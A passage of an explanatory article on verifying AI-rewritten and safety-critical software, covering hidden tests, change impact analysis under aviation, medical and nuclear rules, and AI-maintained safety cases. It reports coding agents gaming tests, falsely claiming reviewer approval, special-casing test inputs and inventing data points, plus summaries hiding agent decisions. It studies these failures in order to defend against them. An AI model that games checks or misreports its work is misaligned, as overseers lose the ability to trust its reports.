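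The problem seems less common in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A team should therefore take approvals from the reviewer's record, never from the author's summary.

Locking the test files is the easiest remedy, and Smolić's team did it for nearly all of its refactoring. This prevents an agent from editing a test, but the agent can still write code that treats the test's inputs as a special case. Hiding the tests from the agent prevents both, and in ImpossibleBench it cut successful cheating to almost zero.

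*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes splitting the tests into visible and hidden ones. The agent sees 40 to 70% of them and works until they pass. The hidden tests check the same behaviour with different wording, use values exactly at a limit, or check that a particular change to the input produces the expected change in the output. For the price importer, the visible test could use 1 200 and a hidden one 3 450.

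When a hidden test fails, a developer may want to show it to the agent so it can fix the fault. TDAD does this in normal use. The test is then no longer independent evidence, and the team needs a new hidden one.

Hiding tests from a model can make its work worse. Cuadron and Gupta found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did 4 to 5 percentage points better when they could see the tests for earlier requests. The tests protected existing behaviour and also showed the models the names and conventions that later requests relied on. A team that hides its tests can still get some of the benefit by putting those names in the written task.

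Hiding the tests from an agent doesn't make up for a test suite that checks the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could use the tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration program and left the library they had been asked for unused or missing. Agents without the tests built too little of the library.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests added very little to the detection of cheating, while an AI judge worked very well in clear cases. *ImpossibleBench* hid the tests to prevent cheating rather than to detect it, so the two findings don't conflict. Both studies used models from 2025, and an AI judge may do worse in subtle cases.

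Letting a model stop and ask for help can also reduce cheating. When Zhong's team told GPT-5 that it could stop and ask for a person if a task seemed faulty, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. In a large rewrite this would mean more interruptions, but when an agent reports that a test contradicts the specification, the team often needs to know.

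Unlike new software, a rewrite can be tested against the old program, which can supply new hidden tests at any time. The team can wait until the agent has finished, then generate fresh inputs and compare the two programs' answers. It should run the new version on a computer that doesn't have the old program installed, and store the old answers elsewhere, since a new version that calls the old one would pass every comparison.

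## Which checks do safety-critical software and safety documents need after a rewrite?

If a new version of Bun breaks a web page, its developers can fix the error a few days later, but an error in the software of a heart monitor or an aircraft may injure somebody before it is fixed. The maker therefore needs evidence that a new version is safe before anyone uses it, and a regulator or certification body often has to accept that evidence. Engineers commonly organise the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

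After a small change, engineers use change impact analysis to find which tests, reviews and calculations the change could have affected, and they repeat only those. A complete rewrite can affect nearly all of them.

### How change impact analysis works

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines impact analysis as determining how a change to one function or component will affect others in the same system and other systems.

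In an invented example, a hospital blanket warms patients after surgery. One function in its software reads the temperature sensor, and the heater control, the alarm and the display all use the result. A programmer simplifies the function, and it now drops the decimals. The analysis should flag all three parts that use the result, although nobody edited them. An alarm set for 42.8 °C, for example, would now sound only when the blanket reached 43 °C.

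To find such connections, engineers need traceability records, which link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, recommend starting from these records to find all the code, manuals, tests and earlier safety analyses that need to change. The team then assesses the risks of making the change and of not making it. It brings in people who between them know the code, the testing and the users, and plans the checks.

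Without traceability records, they write, the analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly. They know of products that reached the market months or years late because the analysis was inadequate, and of others that never got approval. A rewrite can easily break these records. If the records link the blanket's temperature limit to a file called `heater.c`, and an agent replaces that file with three new ones, someone has to update the link.

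The team also has to decide which stage of development to restart from. *So What's an Impact Analysis*, from exida, a company that certifies safety systems, advises restarting from the earliest stage the change affects. After a faithful port, the team might go back to the software design. If the agent also changed what the blanket does, the team would have to go back to the requirements.

According to Myklebust and colleagues, ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses "change" for an alteration during a product's life and "modification" for the creation of a new product from an existing one. A complete rewrite could arguably be either, an ambiguity that also caused trouble for chardet.

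DO-178C is the main software standard in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to use it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A company that modifies approved software should work out how far the changes extend, what they affect and what it must verify again, then do that verification and report the results. The FAA accepts other methods, but a company that chooses this one must follow it in all applicable respects.

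The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what the analysis of a change should cover. The list includes the code, requirements, processor, configuration data, development environment and tools, even when a company only moves to a new version of a tool. It also includes unmodified parts that the change affects. A company that starts using a coding agent, or switches to a newer model, would presumably have to include that in the analysis too.

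### Which changes need new approval?

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) before selling a changed device if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, for better or worse.

*Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this rule for software. The table shows how this guidance applies to several kinds of revision.

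| Revision | New 510(k)? |
|---|---|
| A security fix with no other effect | Probably not |
| A correction that only restores the approved specification | Probably not |
| A new company logo, which touches many parts of the code | Probably not |
| Minor changes that make the code easier to maintain | Unlikely |
| A move from C to C++ | Depends on how much code has to change |
| A complete rewrite of a core algorithm, with the same performance claims | Possibly |
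| A significant rewrite of the software | Likely |

The risk of a rewrite depends more on what the edited files do than on how many there are. One edit to an alarm limit can be more dangerous to patients than a new logo that changes dozens of files. The FDA still treats a significant rewrite as a risk in itself, even if the manufacturer intends no change in behaviour, because the rewrite can affect the device's performance and the features that control its risks.

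A maker must file a new submission if its assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, even if the software passes every test. One reason for caution is that software errors are systematic. A faulty function fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault, so engineers can't estimate the chance of failure the way they would for a part that wears out. If they can't estimate the overall chance of harm either, the FDA advises them to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. A maker presumably couldn't call a rewrite low-risk just because its coding agent gets only one edit in a thousand wrong.

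The FDA also guards against small changes adding up. Makers should compare each new version with the device the FDA last cleared, not just with the previous version. If a maker raises a limit by 5% ten times, considering each change insignificant, the limit ends up 63% higher than the one the FDA cleared. AI revision makes this rule more important, because ten rounds of changes that once took years could now take a month.

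This guidance is not legally binding, but the regulation it explains is. It also refers to older quality rules. According to a notice on the companion guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the FDA has since adopted rules based on the international standard ISO 13485, which it considers substantially similar to the older ones.

The FDA's older guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation*, applies well to AI rewriting. It argues that software needs more control than hardware, though managers may think it needs less because it is so quick and easy to change. A small local change can have large effects elsewhere, so after any change the developer should test both the change and the unchanged parts it might have damaged.

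### When everything has changed

All these rules work best when a revision leaves most of the product unchanged. Suppose the blanket's software has 40 components, and each takes a week to review and test again. Simplifying the sensor function affects four of them, including the function itself, so the analysis cuts the checking from 40 weeks to four. If an agent ports the whole program to Rust, which might take a day, all 40 components need checking again and the analysis saves none of the 40 weeks.

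Some of the old evidence would remain useful.

| Evidence for the old blanket | After a faithful port |
|---|---|
| List of hazards | Mostly valid, but the new program may fail in new ways |
| Requirements | Valid if the blanket should still do the same things |
| Tests | Usable if they don't depend on the old language, but the team must run them again |
| Code reviews | Start again |
| Measurements of how fast the software responds | Start again |
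| Years of safe use | Apply only to the old program |

The list of hazards is easy to overlook. Crashing was usually better than corrupting memory for Bun, but in a ventilator a crash could be the worst possible outcome, so engineers would have to ask what happens to the patient while the program restarts.

When a company wants to reuse older aircraft software, the FAA asks it to examine how that software has performed in earlier installations. Even if a rewritten program behaves the same in every test, it has no such history, and years of safe use cannot be replaced quickly.

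*Accountable Partial Understanding* (2026) describes traditional safety cases as relying on a fairly stable product, fairly stable evidence and changes that people manage. AI systems can now change the code, tools and instructions faster than people can update the safety argument. The paper still considers safety cases among the most important ways to manage this, provided they record which events would invalidate the evidence.

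A team can avoid some of the problem by porting one component at a time. Each port then affects only a few other components, and the team can stop if the first ten go badly. The FDA notes that unintended effects are less likely in software with clear boundaries between its parts. But this takes longer, and components in two languages have to work together for a while. The team also can't avoid a new submission this way, because the FDA would compare the finished port with the device it last cleared.

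### The Idaho National Laboratory trial

Bhave and colleagues tried to use coding agents within a strict nuclear quality system. Their program, TMAP8, simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion reactors. Although fusion programs don't have to, TMAP8 follows NQA-1, a nuclear industry quality standard with about 150 software requirements.

The agents added two validation cases, each comparing the program's results with a published experiment. Although this was new work, the same quality rules would apply to a rewrite.

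The person who directs the agent is the author of the code, however much of it the agent produces, and is fully responsible for it. A different person must review the work. If the agent counted as the author, the person who prompted it could claim to be the independent reviewer. Under the laboratory's quality plan, an AI reviewer cannot replace the human one, even if it is told to look for faults.

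Each commit must disclose how much AI was involved and link to a description of what changed and why. The team also stored the agents' session logs with the code. Automatic checks reject contributions that lack these records or fail the validation tests. Bhave and colleagues treat code that adds bulk without making the program more useful, clearer or easier to test as a defect.

In the first case, Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had to reproduce a published model of how tritium escapes from a ceramic damaged by radiation. Heating gradually repairs the damage and releases trapped tritium. The agent left out the term for this repair, repeating an ambiguity in the original paper, so the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and extensive testing exposed the error, which the automatic checks alone had not caught.

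With the agent's help, the researchers later tuned the model's parameters, which reduced its typical error from 23.1% to 9.2%. Such tuning can hide a missing term because the other parameters shift to compensate, so a good match with the experiment would not have proved that the model's physics was complete.

For the second case, OpenAI's Codex had no published model to copy, and it was useful for trying out several explanations quickly. But when the researchers asked it to read the experimental measurements off a graph, it ignored some points and invented others without expressing any doubt, so a person had to read off the values by hand.

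Bhave and colleagues chose validation cases partly because their answers are known, which should make errors easy to detect. Both mistakes show a limit of this approach. The missing term came from the publication the agent was supposed to match, and the invented points would have become the known answers, so a test against them could have passed a wrong model or rejected a correct one.

The session logs were long, so Bhave and colleagues also had AI write readable summaries. These summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". The researchers observed this in one project and don't count how often it happened, but it matters for an audit. Someone investigating an accident may want to know why the agent rejected a safer design, and the summary may not mention that the agent considered one.

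They suggest telling the agent to preserve its critical decisions and, to save space, keeping full logs of recent work but simplifying or compressing older logs. Compression that preserves every word would be harmless, but a simplified log could have the same gaps as a summary, and investigators often need old records. A medical company that must keep the audit trail described in 21 CFR 11.10(e) should be especially reluctant to simplify it.

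In long sessions the agents sometimes failed to follow written instructions, including ones about required procedures. The researchers therefore recommend having a script add the log at every commit, so that this step doesn't depend on the agent.

Such a validation case took about six hours, compared with four to five days for a similar earlier one, though the researchers stress that this was not a controlled comparison. They also found that faster writing left more to review, and that the agents tended to overcomplicate things. The rule on independent human review would be hard to satisfy for a port the size of Bun's, which would take one person years to read.

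### One degree too many

A safety case can become wrong even if every document remains tidy and consistent. Here is part of the safety case for the warming blanket.

```text
Claim     The blanket never gets hotter than 43 °C.
Limit     The software switches the heater off at 41 °C.
Evidence  In test T12, the blanket warmed by up to
          1.5 °C after the heater switched off.
```

The argument works because 41 + 1.5 = 42.5, which is below 43. Nurses then complain that the heater switches off too often. The maker raises the limit to 42 °C and asks an AI system to update all the documents.

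```text
Claim     The blanket never gets hotter than 43 °C.
Limit     The software switches the heater off at 42 °C.
Evidence  In test T12, the blanket warmed by up to
          1.5 °C after the heater switched off.
```

Now the blanket can reach about 43.5 °C, so the evidence contradicts the claim. But the AI system did what the maker asked. The new limit matches the code, the description of the test is still accurate, the text reads as well as before, and a search for the old limit would find nothing.

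A more extensive edit could do more harm. If the AI system also changed the 41 °C limit recorded for T12 in the test report, to make the documents agree, the report would describe a test that nobody had carried out.

In a similar example from the FDA, a surgical robot stops if two sensors disagree about the position of an instrument, and its maker widens the permitted difference to reduce false alarms. The maker's analysis shows that the wider limit is still safe. Even so, the FDA would require a new 510(k), because the maker has changed a feature that protects patients from serious harm. By the same reasoning, the blanket's new limit might well need one, even if a new test showed that the blanket stayed below 43 °C.

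Software can catch some of these problems by following the links between claims and evidence. fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance* describes a tool that marks the connected parts of an argument when someone questions one part. It would mark the blanket's claim as soon as the limit changed. These marks show only potential effects, so a safety engineer has to decide which are real. An engineer can manage that for one changed limit, but after a complete rewrite the tool would mark nearly every claim.

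Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, describes the same problem in a scientific analysis where step 8 uses data from step 2. If an agent changes step 2 without telling anyone, the researcher doesn't know that the result of step 8 is out of date. Barnes recommends tracking when each file was produced and logging every file change, whoever made it. The same method could be used in a safety case to flag T12 because it is older than the limit it supports.

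Safety cases for AI models may become outdated especially quickly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that retraining, new data and new tools can each invalidate earlier evidence. It recommends comparing every new version with the previous one, dating each piece of evidence, and linking it to the version it came from.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the abilities needed to pursue hidden goals. It compares this safety case with practice in aviation, rail and nuclear energy, where operators maintain a safety case for as long as the system is in use. It concludes that without a defined way to keep a safety case valid, even a good one "degrades silently". It also stresses the need to define the system clearly, including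 the tools the model can use, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the safety case still covers the system after an update.

### Having AI update the safety case

The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). Writing and maintaining such documents by hand can take months and often introduces errors, so it makes sense to try using AI for this work.

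The most limited use of AI is to suggest what to check. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) gives a language model the reason for a change and has it select the requirements that the change might affect, justify each selection, and rank the selections by its confidence in them. Another model then checks whether each requirement and its justification fit the reason for the change, and an analyst reviews what remains.

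The important error rate here is the share of affected requirements that the model misses. Suppose a product has 1,000 requirements and a change affects 20 of them. The model lists 50 as possibly affected, including 19 of the 20. The analyst reads 50 requirements instead of 1,000, but has no reason to check the affected one that the model left out. After ten such changes, about ten affected requirements would have gone unreviewed.

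False alarms only waste time, so a safety team should accept many of them to reduce misses. It can estimate its own miss rate by running the method on past changes whose effects it already knows. It should also have people search for further affected requirements in a sample of cases, since reviewing the model's list won't show which ones it missed. Wrong but persuasive justifications from the model could mislead both the analyst and the second model.

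In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), engineers mark in advance the claims whose evidence is incomplete or needs monitoring. They reopen the affected claims when the software is updated or when an alert persists while it is running. They then decide whether each claim needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review, starting with those that matter most for safety and taking cost into account.

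Marking uncertain claims would help a team decide where to spend its effort after a rewrite, but only if the right claims are marked. Nobody would have marked the claim that the blanket stays below 43 °C as uncertain, because a good test supported it until somebody changed the limit.

*LLMs as Judges* uses language models, aided by formal rules, to review safety cases. Rules can reliably find a claim with no evidence attached, but they are less useful when the evidence is present and no longer supports the claim, as with test T12. To find that fault, the reviewer has to open the test report and add 1.5 to 42. A current model can easily do this sum when asked, but in a safety case with 400 supporting documents, it first has to identify the sum as relevant.

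An AI system that edits the safety case directly could cause more damage. In DELEGATE-52, models damaged much shorter documents. A safety engineer would have to compare every number and claim with the previous version. It would be safer for the AI system to propose each edit separately and for a person to accept or reject it.

### Should AI write safety documents at all?

Some regulators have been open to automatically generated safety documents. In its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA wrote that the documents supporting certification "can also be auto generated". Graydon and Lehman, safety researchers at NASA, quote this in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) as an example of the "buzz" about AI in certification. They set out to see whether any science supported these claims.

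In much of the recent research, AI writes new safety cases instead of maintaining old ones. For example, Odu, Belle and Wang tried this for a self-driving car system in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. Writing a new document is a harder test of a model's knowledge, but revising one has its own danger, since readers may trust the new text because experts approved the old one.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people produce good safety cases because they struggle to write them or despite the struggle. If the struggle is only a nuisance, AI should remove it. But if engineers discover hazards while working out why a system is safe, a fluent AI-written safety case could be worth less than a clumsy one they wrote themselves.

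Engineers probably learn little from renumbering 400 references, and AI could do this well, with a program checking every link. But deciding whether T12 still supports the claim is probably the kind of struggle that reveals a hazard. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it.

Using AI to write the documents is unlikely to change who is legally responsible. The FDA holds a device's maker responsible for showing that its software is valid, even if contractors do the work or supply the components. It also warns that checking one's own work is extremely difficult, and that an independent evaluation is always better where possible. If an AI system rewrites both a program and its safety case, then reviews the two for consistency, that review would have very little independence.

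### A checking sequence

The steps below are for a team that has already decided what its new version should do. "Required" means the step is mandatory under a rule or standard for at least some products. "Evidence" means studies or trials support the step. "Recommended" means the step is sensible but has little direct evidence to support it.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the old version with its requirements, tests and evidence | Recommended | FAA best practice starts from an identified earlier version |
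| 2. Analyse the impact, including tools and unedited parts | Required | IEC 61508, and aviation companies that use the FAA method |
| 3. Find out whether a regulator must approve the new version | Required | The US rule on 510(k) submissions |
| 4. Make deliberate changes in behaviour separately | Recommended | Real regressions are easier to see |
| 5. Compare old and new on fresh inputs, especially near safety limits | Evidence | Ordinary tests passed about a fifth of the altered programs in one study |
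| 6. Plant errors to see whether the tests catch them | Evidence | Nearly 40% of one project's first AI-written unit tests were useless |
| 7. Run the complete set of tests | Required | The laboratory's quality plan, described by Bhave and colleagues |
| 8. Check every claim and limit in the safety case against evidence from the new version | Recommended | *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* |
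| 9. Have a qualified person who did not make the change review it | Required | NQA-1; the FDA also recommends independent review |
| 10. Keep the complete session logs | Evidence, from one project | AI summaries hid some of the agents' decisions |
| 11. Release the new version in stages | Recommended | Fewer people meet an error before somebody notices it |

Steps 1 to 4 should come before the agent writes any code. If the impact analysis shows that checking would take 40 weeks, the team might port four components and leave the other 36 alone. Recording how the old program behaves is also much easier while the people who understand it still work on it.

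Step 8 comes after the tests because the safety case needs their results. For the blanket, someone would repeat T12 with the new program and the new limit, then add the measured temperature to the argument. If the blanket reached 43.5 °C, the team would have to lower the limit or make the heater cool faster. Changing the claim to 44 °C would also make the document consistent, but only a medical expert could decide whether that is safe for a patient's skin.

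The last step is unsuitable when a single failure could kill someone. A maker could instead run both versions of the blanket's program at the same time, with only the old one controlling the heater.
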